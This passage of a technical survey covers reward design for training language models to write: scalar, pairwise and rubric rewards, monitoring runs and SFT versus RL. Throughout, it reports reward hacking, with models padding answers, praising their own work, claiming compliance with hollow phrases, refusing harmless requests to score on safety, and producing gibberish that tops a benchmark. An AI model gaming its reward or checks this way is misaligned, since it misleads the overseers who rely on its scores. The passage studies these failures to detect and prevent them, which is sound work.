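Their test on short greetings, which they describe as a check that RL doesn't cause mode collapse, comes closest to measuring variety. The test scores a model by the share of its greetings that a judge rates excellent, and the eight-billion-parameter model's score rose from 68.0 to 93.6 per cent. This score doesn't measure variety, because a model that wrote the same excellent greeting every time would get 100 per cent.

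*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) trains for variety. It follows the same sequence as LongWriter-Zero, with further pretraining on human fiction and then RL on story prompts, and examines the effect of each phase. For the other projects, the simplest check would be to run the audit described earlier on answers from an SFT model and an RL model, both of which Wu and colleagues already had.

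## Choosing a reward for writing, and how models exploit it

LongWriter-Zero learned its stock openings because its reward model scored them highly. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises while the quality it should measure stays flat or falls. Developers have mainly used three kinds of reward for prose, and the kind affects how soon reward hacking happens and which habits it produces.

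A scalar preference model, such as LongWriter-Zero's, takes one text and outputs one number. A pairwise judge takes two answers to the same prompt, writes a critique and then scores both. A rubric is a list of criteria that a judge model checks the text against. The table compares what each method requires for one training step with 512 answers, 16 to each of 32 prompts.

| Reward | What the developer needs first | Work per step | Known exploits |
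|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar preference model | Tens or hundreds of thousands of human comparisons | 512 readings, with no text to generate | Length, self-praise, a favourite theme or opening |
| Pairwise judge | Human comparisons and some example critiques | About 500 written critiques, twice that with two votes | Bias towards the first or second answer, surface patterns |
| Rubric | Criteria for each prompt, usually written by a model | 512 judge calls for whole lists, or about 3,800 for one criterion at a time | Padding, half-met criteria, empty claims of compliance |

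The figure of 3,800 assumes 7.5 criteria per prompt. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, list extra tokens and delay among the drawbacks of rubrics. They also report that the makers of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 describe using rubric-like criteria in training. GLM-5's criteria include expressiveness, creativity and coherence.

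### Comparing each answer with a random member of its group

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, trained a pairwise judge on Chinese writing and then used it to train a base model without any example answers. Both the judge and the writer started from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B-Base. They built the judge in four steps:

1. They took 30,000 human choices between pieces of writing and kept about 10,000. In these, an existing scalar model scored the winner highly and the loser much lower.
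2. They wrote a prompt that asks the judge to draw up criteria for the particular request, criticise both answers and score each from 0 to 10.
3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote critiques for 1,000 of the pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers kept the 500 pairs on which Claude agreed with the human choice both times, and fine-tuned the judge on the resulting 1,000 critiques.
4. They trained the judge further with GRPO. It earned 1 for scoring the human favourite higher and −1 for scoring it lower. A correct verdict by less than two points earned proportionally less.

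Claude scored the first answer higher about 60 per cent of the time, although the better answer came first in only half the prompts. After fine-tuning, the new judge scored the second answer higher more often. RL brought it close to an even split.

The finished judge agreed with the human choice on only 57.5 per cent of pairs in one test of creative and workplace writing and 54.8 per cent in a test of everyday messages. A scalar model trained on all 200,000 of the company's comparisons scored 64.7 and 62.8 per cent. Jia and colleagues stopped training the judge early because their method discards prompts on which the judge's attempts are all right or all wrong, and by the end it was discarding more than 95 per cent of prompts.

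To train the writer, they introduced Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO), a variant of GRPO. The model writes 16 answers to a prompt, and the program picks one at random as the reference. The judge then compares the others with it. If $S_i$ is the judge's score for answer $i$ and $S_{\text{ref}}$ its score for the reference, the advantage is simply

$$A_i = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } S_i > S_{\text{ref}} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

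The reference comes from the current model, so it improves as the model does. Jia and colleagues considered using the best answer from an earlier round, but the model would soon have been writing better ones.

A very good or very bad reference makes nearly all the advantages equal, which teaches the model little. BRPO therefore drops a prompt if

$$\frac{\left|\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\right|}{G} > 0.6$$

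where $G$ is the number of answers. With 16 answers, this means dropping the prompt when 13 or more get the same advantage. A perfectly consistent judge would accept only 9 of the 16 possible references, so the filter would discard about 44 per cent of prompts.

A judge that is right only 57.5 per cent of the time can still train a model. An answer that is truly better than the reference gets an average reward of $0.575 - 0.425 = 0.15$, and a worse one gets −0.15. Random errors cancel out over many thousands of comparisons, but systematic errors remain, and the model learns to exploit them.

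### The unreadable model that topped a benchmark

For comparison, Jia and colleagues trained the same base model with GRPO and the scalar model. They also applied both methods to a model that had already been through SFT. They tested the results on WritingBench and on their own set of 211 requests. For their own set, they scored the answers with a separate preference model, trained on human judgements of earlier answers to the same requests.

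| Model | WritingBench | Own test set |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Base model, scalar reward | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Base model, pairwise reward (Writing-Zero) | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| SFT | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| SFT, then scalar reward | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| SFT, then pairwise reward (Writing-R1) | 8.68 | 3.93 |

The model with the highest WritingBench score, 8.87, had begun to write largely unreadable answers during training, and the researchers struck the score out of their table. Because WritingBench's critic can give its highest score to such text, small differences on that benchmark, including those in *LongWriter-Zero*, deserve little weight.

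The judge that was less accurate on the paper's own test produced the better writing model. This may be because it has to write a critique, which forces it to consider the content. BRPO could also explain the result, since it caps the reward at 1, so a text with a very high score gains no more than one that narrowly beats the reference. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it changed both the judge and the algorithm. A run that compared scalar scores under BRPO's rule could do so and would take little compute.

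The pairwise reward beat the scalar one by 1.01 points when training started from the base model, but by only 0.24 when it started from the SFT model. Perhaps a model that already writes properly has to change more before it produces the strange texts that a scalar reward model overrates.

People compared the SFT-based models on 166 requests. They preferred Writing-R1 to the SFT model on 47, preferred the SFT model on 13, and rated the two equal on 106. Writing-R1 won 28 comparisons against the model trained with the scalar reward, lost 18 and tied 120, a lead that could easily be due to chance. Jia and colleagues report no human comparison for Writing-Zero, so the claim that a model can beat SFT without any examples is supported only by their automatic score.

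The rewards differ most clearly in how much the models trained on them praise their own work. Many models follow a piece of writing with an explanation of how well it meets the request. These explanations took up 22 per cent of the average answer from the scalar-trained base model, 10 per cent for the SFT model and under 5 per cent for Writing-Zero. But the habit didn't disappear. When asked for a farewell card to a cat after 15 years together, Writing-R1 wrote one card and then explained it in five numbered points, while the scalar-trained SFT model offered four cards and a note on their design.

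### Turning quality into a checklist

Rubrics break quality down into criteria that a person can read and change. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a strong model write a separate list of 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, based on a reference answer. The simplest reward is the weighted share of the criteria that an answer meets:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

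Here $c_j$ is 1 if answer $y$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 if not. The weight $w_j$ is 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for a pitfall to avoid. Suppose the rubric for an essay on rent control requires a clear position (essential), data and a counter-argument (both important), and no padding (a pitfall). A padded essay that meets the other three criteria scores $2.4/3.3 = 0.73$, while an essay that lacks only the data scores $2.6/3.3 = 0.79$.

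In a second version, which did best, the judge reads the whole list of criteria and gives one overall mark. The model was Qwen2.5-7B, trained with GRPO on medical questions and tested on HealthBench, where doctors wrote the criteria.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| RL, judge gives a mark without a rubric | 23.9% |
| RL, judge compares with a reference answer | 31.7% |
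| RL, rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| RL, rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| RL, rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

SFT appears to do much worse here, but HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, so it tests what the rubric-trained models were trained to do. GPT-4o-mini judged answers in both training and evaluation. The tasks were in medicine and science, where listing what a good answer contains is much easier than it is for a story.

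Two other results bear on writing. Using the same list of criteria for every prompt, with items such as "response is concise", worked worse than making a list for each prompt. Removing all the pitfall criteria left the score unchanged at 37.2 per cent. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that a model can't easily predict which mistakes another model will make.

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, used rubrics to try to reduce what they call an "AI-like" and preachy tone. They collected over 10,000 rubrics from people and models and used about 5,000 training examples to produce Rubicon, a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Simply adding more rubrics helped little, and relying on a single rubric risked letting the model exploit it. Training on strict instructions and creative tasks together lowered overall performance, so they trained on instructions first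 and open-ended tasks afterwards.

In their reward, failing a critical criterion can cancel the credit for all the others, and extra credit for one quality shrinks once it passes a threshold. In early runs, the model still exploited shortcuts. The researchers looked through answers with suspiciously high rewards, sorted the tricks and wrote a further rubric against them. They could then train for longer without sudden jumps in reward.

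Rubicon's average over seven benchmarks rose from 65.29 to 70.50. Its creative writing score rose from 77.82 to 81.89 and its WritingBench score from 75.65 to 80.11, but its IFEval score fell by almost two points.

The evidence on tone is thinner, consisting of sample answers without counts of phrases or layouts. The criteria in the "plain narrative" rubric are short sentences, physical detail, restrained emotion and a calm acceptance of life and death. The answer below it, to a question about feeling alive, is titled "The Moment the Mountain Spoke Back" and begins "I remember the exact moment the alpine wind ceased its whisper", which few readers would call plain. If a model followed this rubric closely, every narrator would accept fate calmly, and a new formula would replace the old one.

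### Meeting the criteria with a worse answer

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguished two ways rubric training goes wrong. The judge may misapply the rubric, or the rubric may leave something out. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the judges' verdicts.

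To catch misapplied criteria, they looked only at credit that the model had newly gained since the previous checkpoint. Let $N_{i,k}$ be 1 if the training judge has just begun to credit criterion $k$ on prompt $i$, and let $J_{i,k}$ be 1 if all three panel members reject that criterion. With $w_{i,k}$ as the criterion's weight,

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\, N_{i,k}\, J_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\, N_{i,k}}$$

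With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this rate rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science, so by the end about two thirds or more of each new gain was false. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent, with no upward trend. Gunjal and colleagues had used GPT-4o-mini as their judge, which is a reason to treat their numbers with some caution.

The false credits fell into three groups. In 36 per cent of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion, for instance by naming a drug's side effects without saying which was dangerous. In 35 per cent, the judge inferred something that wasn't in the answer. In the remaining 29 per cent, the answer was only roughly on the right topic. The proportions were much the same for both judges, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many such errors as the other judge.

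A better judge didn't solve the second problem. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the answers from before training on 78.4 per cent when it judged without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85.

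Mahmoud and colleagues point to the content of the rubrics, which put about 90 per cent of the weight on things an answer should include and under 9 per cent on errors or faults it should avoid. Someone writing a rubric can list ten facts that belong in an answer, but can't list every way to make it bloated or misleading. The model therefore adds material. The researchers say this is a correlation, and they didn't test it by training on rebalanced rubrics. The same imbalance would be at least as harmful in an essay, where much of the skill is knowing what to leave out.

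Shan and Shao describe related tricks in which a model repeats the rubric's keywords ("I have ensured safety") or satisfies one criterion at the expense of another, for example by refusing harmless requests to score well on safety.

One remedy is to keep changing the rubric during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this by removing about 30 or 50 per cent of the criteria. It scores all the answers in a GRPO group on the same reduced list, so their scores remain comparable. Every 20 steps, the researchers scored the model with the training judge and with a stronger judge from another family. Without dropout, the training judge's score kept rising after the stronger judge's had peaked. Late in training, the model also collapsed into "low-entropy, template-like responses", whereas its answers stayed varied with dropout.

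That collapse is direct evidence that RL can produce formulaic text without a teacher model to copy. But the best scores with and without dropout were about equal, so dropout mainly helps when training goes on too long.

### Penalties that change during training

A rubric covers only what somebody thought to write down. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, argue that preference models are still useful for this reason, since they can register qualities that nobody has put into words. Their method, Dynalize, keeps the preference model and adds penalties for whatever tricks appear during training:

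$$\text{reward} = s(x, y) - \lambda\,\big(h_1(x, y) + \dots + h_m(x, y)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the preference model's score, and $m$ is the number of penalties in force at that point in training. The value of $h_j$ is 1 if a judge finds behaviour $j$ in the answer and 0 otherwise. The researchers set $\lambda$, the size of each penalty, to 0.5. A story that scores 12.0 but triggers three penalties therefore gets a reward of 10.5, less than a story that scores 11.0 and triggers none.

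Every five steps, a large model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent answers, two from each of 16 prompts, and is told which scored above their group's average. It looks for bad habits only in the above-average answers, because the reward already discourages the rest. It can add one penalty at a time, and only for a habit it finds in answers to at least two prompts. A second check rejects penalties that overlap with an existing one. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then applies the whole list to every answer. A penalty lapses when the habit it targets no longer appears.

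Baldo and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 200 steps on each of two tasks. The first was writing short stories, scored by a public reward model based on people's choices between stories. The second was writing a counsellor's next reply, scored by a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. The outside tests were EQ-Bench Creative Writing, scored out of 100, and MindEval, scored from 1 to 6.

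| Task and reward | Best outside score | Outside score at step 200 | Reward model's score, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |

In both tasks, the model trained without penalties earned more reward and ended with worse outside scores.

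Without penalties, almost all the stories came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. About 60 per cent of the counselling replies began with "Okay", up from almost none. These habits give no reason to object when a story or reply is read on its own, so the reward model could keep rewarding them. Habits also appeared in the reasoning that the model writes before its answer, although the reward model was never given that reasoning. The share of reasoning texts that mentioned r/WritingPrompts, the forum the story prompts came from, rose from 1 to 59 per cent.

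On MindEval, the score for natural language free of repeated phrases and templates fell the most, from 3.29 at the best checkpoint to 2.52 late in training. With penalties, it was 3.66. This result is about as close as any of these experiments comes to the complaint about formulaic prose, and the reward caused the decline.

The penalties for stories also show that a model can exploit structure as well as words. GLM 5.2 wrote 15 of these penalties over the run. They cover stakes that grow to cosmic scale, sentimental epilogues after the story has ended, villains who change sides after one short speech, and guilt that a last-minute revelation explains away. Counting words and phrases would not have detected most of these.

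Dynalize reacts only after a habit has appeared. Even with penalties in use, "Okay" spread as fast as it did without them until a penalty covered it. Some common habits persisted at a low rate to the end, and the average counselling reply still triggered nearly two of the listed criteria, compared with more than four without penalties. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, instead train an auditor to recognise exploitative answers from activity inside the reward model.

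The evidence for stories has one weakness. GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and gave the outside scores, so the trained model may partly have learned to write what GLM 5.2 scores highly. For counselling, the researchers had two other judges score the same conversations, and both confirmed the result. The researchers report no such check for stories.

### Why a corrected reward model failed too

An alternative is to repair the reward model, which Baldo and colleagues tried for counselling. They took high-scoring, unpenalized answers from training and paired each with a penalized answer to the same prompt. They added these new pairs, about 15,000 in all, to the original 30,000 and trained a new reward model.

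The new reward model was exploitable in the same way, with outside scores rising and then falling while the reward kept climbing. The exploits were mostly new. The old reward model had favoured long-winded replies, while the new one also rewarded curt ones such as "Night." Other old habits, including asking several questions in one reply, came back in a slightly different form.

The standard test of a reward model would not have revealed the problem in advance, since the two reward models agreed with human choices almost equally often, in 78.48 and 78.61 per cent of test pairs. In *Writing-Zero*, too, training with the more accurate reward model led to gibberish. The test measures accuracy on ordinary answers, but training pushes the language model towards unusual ones on which nobody has checked the reward.

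Training on longer conversations didn't help either. Baldo and colleagues had the model write up to four replies to a simulated patient, so that the reward model would receive the earlier replies and might detect repetition. The outside score still peaked and then declined.

### Better stories and more invented facts

A reward for writing can also damage other kinds of text. In *HARPO*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on creative prompts only, with a reward for writing quality. Its score on a creative-writing benchmark rose from 16.95 to 43.35 per cent. But when they had it summarise 831 documents, the share of summaries with claims that the document didn't support rose from 7.34 per cent before training to 24.31 per cent after. The summaries also grew longer throughout training.

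Rewarding only faithfulness to the source did the reverse: unsupported claims fell to 0.72 per cent and the creative score to 9.74. HARPO's combined reward pays for good writing only if the judge finds nothing invented:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + R_{\text{writing}} & \text{if the judge finds no unsupported text} \\[4pt] -\dfrac{\text{length of unsupported text}}{\text{length of answer}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

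The training also starts with mostly creative tasks and gradually moves to factual ones. With this method, 1.08 per cent of summaries were unsupported and the creative score was 27.54. Simply averaging the two rewards gave 3.73 per cent and 28.83.

The order of the tasks may matter more than the formula. When Yu and colleagues kept the mix of tasks constant, their method reached only 4.09 per cent and 23.65, slightly worse than averaging on both measures. They ran each experiment once. The model that detected unsupported claims in the evaluation had also supplied HARPO's training reward, which probably makes HARPO's results look better than they are. This overlap can't explain the sharp rise under the writing-only reward, which didn't use that model's verdicts.

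### Monitoring a run and deciding when to stop

The training reward gave no sign of trouble in any of these cases. A developer needs measurements that the reward doesn't influence, taken on prompts that the model never trains on. The following procedure combines checks from the studies above. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and its thresholds are rules of thumb.

**Set aside the prompts before training.** Three groups are useful:

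- About 300 prompts of the same kind as the training prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues used this many, and Baldo and colleagues used about 1,000 for each task.
- About 100 prompts that differ in length and genre, including some that ask for short texts. LongWriter-Zero's trouble with length showed up mainly on requests unlike those it had trained on.
- About 100 documents to summarise, in order to catch invented facts.

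The first group can be split in half, with one half kept to confirm what the other seems to show. The model can answer 20 prompts from this group 16 times each.

**Measure the starting model, then repeat every 20 to 25 steps.** Keep the sampling settings fixed, and record:

1. The training reward, and next to it the score from a judge of another model family that sees no rubric. For pairwise verdicts, show each pair in both orders.
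2. The average length, and how much of each answer is commentary on itself.
3. The most common first word, and every word whose share of answers has grown sharply. "Galactic" would have stood out here long before it reached every story.
4. Phrase and template counts, and the effective number of ideas in the repeated answers.
5. The share of summaries with unsupported claims.
6. The same word counts for the model's reasoning, if it writes any.

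With 150 answers in each half, a word's rise from 1 to 8 per cent of answers is probably not due to chance. But a program that tracks 10,000 words will find a few such rises by chance, so anyone planning to act on one should first check that the word also spread in the other half.

Developers should read 20 answers at each check. No automatic score can replace this, since WritingBench's critic gave higher scores to gibberish. It also helps to give a strong model a batch of 32 high-scoring answers and ask what they have in common, as Dynalize does.

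**Watch the rubric from the inside.** Developers who train with rubrics can use another signal that needs no outside judge. Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric $C$ into the prompt, sample answers $o$ from the model, and measure how much less likely the same answers are without it:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, C)}\left[\frac{\log \pi_\theta(o \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x, C)}{|o|}\right]$$

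where $|o|$ is the number of tokens. If the average log-probability per token is −0.50 with the rubric and −0.62 without it, $\Delta$ is −0.12. A value closer to zero means that the model writes more as if it had read the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this number peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. The reward from GPT-4o-mini went on rising to the end or nearly so, and would never have told anyone to stop.

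If the judge changes during training, its scores from different steps aren't comparable. Shan and Shao suggest having it rescore a fixed set of answers at intervals and measuring drift as one minus the correlation between the new and original scores. They say this proposal still needs testing.

Training should stop when the outside score has stayed below its best value for three checks while the reward is still rising, since one low score may be noise. It should stop at once if answers become unreadable, if one word or opening takes over without a reason in the prompts, or if unsupported claims double. In either case, the model should be restored to the checkpoint with the best outside score. Resuming from there makes sense only with a changed reward, such as one that penalizes the habit that spread.

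Stopping training in time can achieve much of what the penalties do. In Baldo and colleagues' story experiment, the penalties raised the final score by 5.7 points, from 54.8 to 60.5. Keeping the best checkpoint from the run without penalties would have gained 4.1 of those points with no extra training. For counselling, it would have gained 0.32 of the 0.43 points that the penalties added. These figures slightly overstate the benefit, because the best checkpoint was chosen with the same test used to score it. Choosing the checkpoint on one set of prompts and reporting its quality on another would avoid this bias.

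## Deciding when to use examples, rewards or both

A developer who can monitor a reward still has to decide whether to train on one. That depends on whether anybody can score an answer's quality reliably, whether the starting model ever writes a good answer, how much variety matters, and how much the developer can spend. It makes sense to settle these in that order. If no score is reliable, for instance, RL is a bad idea however large the budget.

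### Testing the scorer before using it

Mathematics and code offer verifiable rewards. For prose, a scorer's agreement with human choices is a poor guide to how well it will work in training, since training with the more accurate reward model in *Writing-Zero* produced unreadable text.

A harder test is to take 50 good texts and spoil a copy of each with a fault that training is likely to produce. The developer might add a paragraph of self-praise, restate every point or move the conclusion into the middle. A scorer that often prefers the spoiled copies isn't ready to train a model. Even if the scorer passes, RL may lead to a fault that nobody thought to test.

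A developer without a reliable scorer can still train on examples, or have a stronger model grade each token that the student writes.

### When good answers are too rare for RL

GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same reward. Suppose each answer either succeeds or fails, and succeeds with probability $p$. The share of groups of $G$ answers that contain both a success and a failure is

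$$U = 1 - (1-p)^G - p^G$$

Suppose a model has a success rate of 1 per cent and generates a group of 16 rollouts for each prompt. Only about 15 per cent of groups contain a success, so the model learns from about five prompts in a batch of 32. If SFT first raises the success rate to 30 per cent, 99.7 per cent of groups contain a success, and almost the whole batch is useful. This is the main case for some SFT before RL. Without SFT, the developer would need groups of about 570 rollouts, roughly 35 times as many, to get the same share.

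When only one response in a group succeeds, it also has a very large influence on the update. In a group of 16, its advantage is +3.87 and each failure's is −0.26. If the only good story in the group happens to open with the weather, the update strongly reinforces that opening.

Developers measure success prompt by prompt because the average success rate can hide a lack of useful groups. A model that always solves 1 per cent of its prompts and never solves the rest has none. *LONGZERO* (Wan and Chen, 2026) had two Qwen3 models answer questions that the models had written themselves, and kept only those that a model got right on some attempts and wrong on others. These made up 17.7 per cent of the questions for one model and 13.1 per cent for the other. Both models got more than two thirds of their questions right every time. Many of the questions they always got wrong were defective, for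 example because two documents contradicted each other.

If only some prompts are too hard for the model, the developer can give it extra help on those alone. Jiang and colleagues describe methods that give the model the beginning of a good answer and let it write the rest. One method applies the SFT loss to the beginning and the RL loss to the model's continuation. Another alternates RL with SFT on the hardest questions.

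The arithmetic applies less directly to prose, because scores are a matter of degree and some essays in a group of 16 mediocre ones will still score higher than others. In *Writing-Zero*, the pairwise reward worked almost as well without SFT as after it. Starting with SFT matters more when the reward depends on a requirement the base model rarely meets, such as a set format or a minimum of 5,000 words.

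### How much SFT to do first

The warm start can be very short. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) found that their base models rarely earned any reward on two puzzle tasks. Ten steps of SFT on worked solutions were enough for RL to begin. At the batch size they list for SFT, that is about 1,300 examples.

*SPEAR* (2026) varied the share of a mathematics dataset that went to SFT before RL on the remainder. The best share for a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was 30 per cent, and more SFT made the final result worse. The paper suggests that too much imitation reduces exploration. But more SFT also left fewer examples for RL, so the experiment can't separate the effect of extra imitation from that of less RL data.

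Many developers start RL from the SFT checkpoint with the best test score. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) show in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* that a checkpoint with a higher score can lead to a worse model after RL. They trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters with SFT and then GRPO, and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks. In one set of runs with Llama 3 8B, the score after SFT explained only 43 per cent of the variation in the score after RL.

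Two practices raised the score after SFT but lowered the score after RL. Training on the shortest examples improved a Mistral model quickly, because short solutions resemble what the model already writes, but after RL it did worse than a model trained on random examples. Training for eight passes over the same data instead of two also gave a better score after SFT and a worse one after RL. With Qwen3 4B, SFT raised the score well above the base model's, but the score after RL fell.

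A better predictor is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 64 attempts. If $c$ of $n$ sampled answers to a problem are right, the estimated chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If 3 of 256 attempts are right, one picked at random is right 1.2 per cent of the time, but a random 64 of them include at least one right answer 58 per cent of the time.

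Suppose model A always solves half the problems and never solves the others, while model B solves every problem 40 per cent of the time. With one attempt per problem, A scores higher, 50 per cent against 40. With 64 attempts, A still solves only half the problems, while B solves practically all of them. GRPO can't improve A on these problems, because all of its answers to a given problem get the same reward. It can improve B, because nearly every group of B's answers contains both right and wrong ones.

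Kang and colleagues tested how well each measure ranked SFT models by their score after RL. When they varied the number of examples and passes over them, the rank correlation for ordinary accuracy was 0.75 with Llama and 0.78 with Mistral. For Pass@64 it was 0.95 and 0.92. The loss on held-out examples, which rises when a model overfits, had similar correlations of 0.94 and 0.90. When they varied which examples the models learned from, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.70 for ordinary accuracy, and 0.94 and 0.98 for Pass@64. Held-out loss doesn't work for that comparison because each dataset has its own held-out examples.

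These results cover only mathematics. The nearest equivalent for essays would be the share of prompts for which at least one of 64 drafts satisfies a trusted reader or judge. Testing 300 prompts this way takes 19,200 drafts, a quarter of what an RL run would generate in 150 steps with 32 prompts per step and 16 answers per prompt.

### Whether SFT only memorises

Researchers also disagree about whether a model can apply what it learns from examples to unfamiliar tasks. The title of Chu and colleagues' *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) summarizes one side's position. In one of the paper's tasks, a model had to combine the values of four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but had other values in some tests. Models trained with SFT did well under the familiar rules but often failed under the new ones, while those trained with RL were more robust.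 According to Lin and colleagues, the RL models had started from an SFT checkpoint, so they had been trained with both methods.

Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with the card game and with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In Sokoban training, the prompt always named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". When a test prompt renamed them 1 to 4, the SFT model's success fell from 98 per cent to zero. When the researchers kept the new prompt but scored the answers by the old names, success rose to 93 per cent. The model could still solve the puzzle, but it had learned to ignore the move names in the prompt because they never changed during training.

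They fixed this by giving the moves random names in every training example. They also tried examples with written reasoning. The table shows success rates for the Qwen model on Sokoban.

| Training | Familiar puzzles | Renamed moves (1–4) | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| SFT, answers only, varied prompts | 91% | 89% | 9% |
| SFT with reasoning | 100% | 80% | 28% |
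| SFT with reasoning, varied prompts | 100% | 98% | 40% |
| Short SFT, then RL | 90% | 69% | 10% |

Varied prompts fixed the problem with instructions, but the model also needed the reasoning for harder puzzles. With both, SFT also beat RL in most of the card-game tests. The exception was the Llama model with five cards, where RL solved 37 per cent and SFT solved 23 per cent.

This is good evidence that fixed prompts caused much of SFT's failure, but it doesn't show that RL is unnecessary. The reasoning examples came from a Qwen3-8B model that the researchers had first trained with RL on the same tasks, so SFT relied on solutions found through RL. The RL baseline was also weak in places. The Llama version solved only 43 per cent of even the familiar Sokoban puzzles.

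The equivalent mistake in a dataset of writing tasks would be to word every request the same way and give every answer the same layout. A student model might then use that layout for a letter or a eulogy, regardless of what the user asked for.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that SFT's poor reputation is also partly due to some studies having stopped training too early. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long reasoning written by a larger Qwen3 model. After one pass through the data, the model was better at mathematics, but it had improved little at coding and science and had become worse at following instructions. With further passes, its performance on several of these other tasks dipped, then recovered and rose above the base model's. Its answers became very long during the dip and shorter afterwards,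 so developers can use answer length as a rough sign of progress.

The next table compares the base model with four models, each trained for eight passes over about 20,000 examples. The last column is a reward model's average score for answers to open-ended requests.

| Training examples | Mathematics (MATH500) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) | Instructions (IFEval) | Open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
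| None (base model) | 77.8% | 37.5% | 64.2% | 0.53 |
| Model's reasoning and answer | 95.1% | 55.1% | 68.9% | 1.42 |
| Model's answer only | 82.4% | 40.3% | 71.7% | 2.11 |
| Human-written solutions | 74.8% | 20.4% | 52.8% | −0.45 |
| An arithmetic game, with reasoning | 91.5% | 43.8% | 61.3% | 1.36 |

The human-written solutions did worst, although they answered the same questions as the synthetic ones. Many were terse or skipped steps, so human authorship alone doesn't make an example worth copying. For open-ended requests, the synthetic answers worked best without the reasoning. But a reward model scored those results, and it may just give higher scores to tidy, model-written prose.

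The benefits depended on the student's size. A model with 1.7 billion parameters gained little or got worse, and its answers stayed long. Training on long reasoning also made models more willing to answer harmful requests. Rationalisations such as "for educational purposes" appeared in 67.3 per cent of responses after this training, 31.0 per cent after training on the answers alone and 6.3 per cent in the base model.

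Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with GRPO, using the same base model, questions and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning benchmarks, but results on the general tests were mixed. They don't conclude that SFT is better overall, because the two methods used different amounts of computation and GRPO depends heavily on the reward.

The slogan is therefore too simple, but the advice from this work depends on whether RL follows SFT. Eight passes over the data helped Ren and colleagues' models, which had no RL afterwards. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, eight passes left less for RL to improve. A developer who plans to use RL should stop SFT earlier.

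### Letting the student write and the teacher grade

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and a teacher grades every token. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, introduced it as part of a more general loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[D(x,y)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[D(x,y)\big]$$

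Here $D(x,y)$ is the average divergence between the teacher's and the student's next-token probabilities along the text $y$, and $\lambda$ is the share of texts that the student writes. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives distillation on fixed texts, and $\lambda = 1$ makes it fully on-policy. The students were T5 models of 77 to 800 million parameters that had already been through SFT. On-policy distillation then improved them 2.1 times as much as older distillation methods did on summaries, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic.

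Thinking Machines implements the method with ordinary RL software. The student writes an answer, the teacher reads it once, and each token gets the advantage

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

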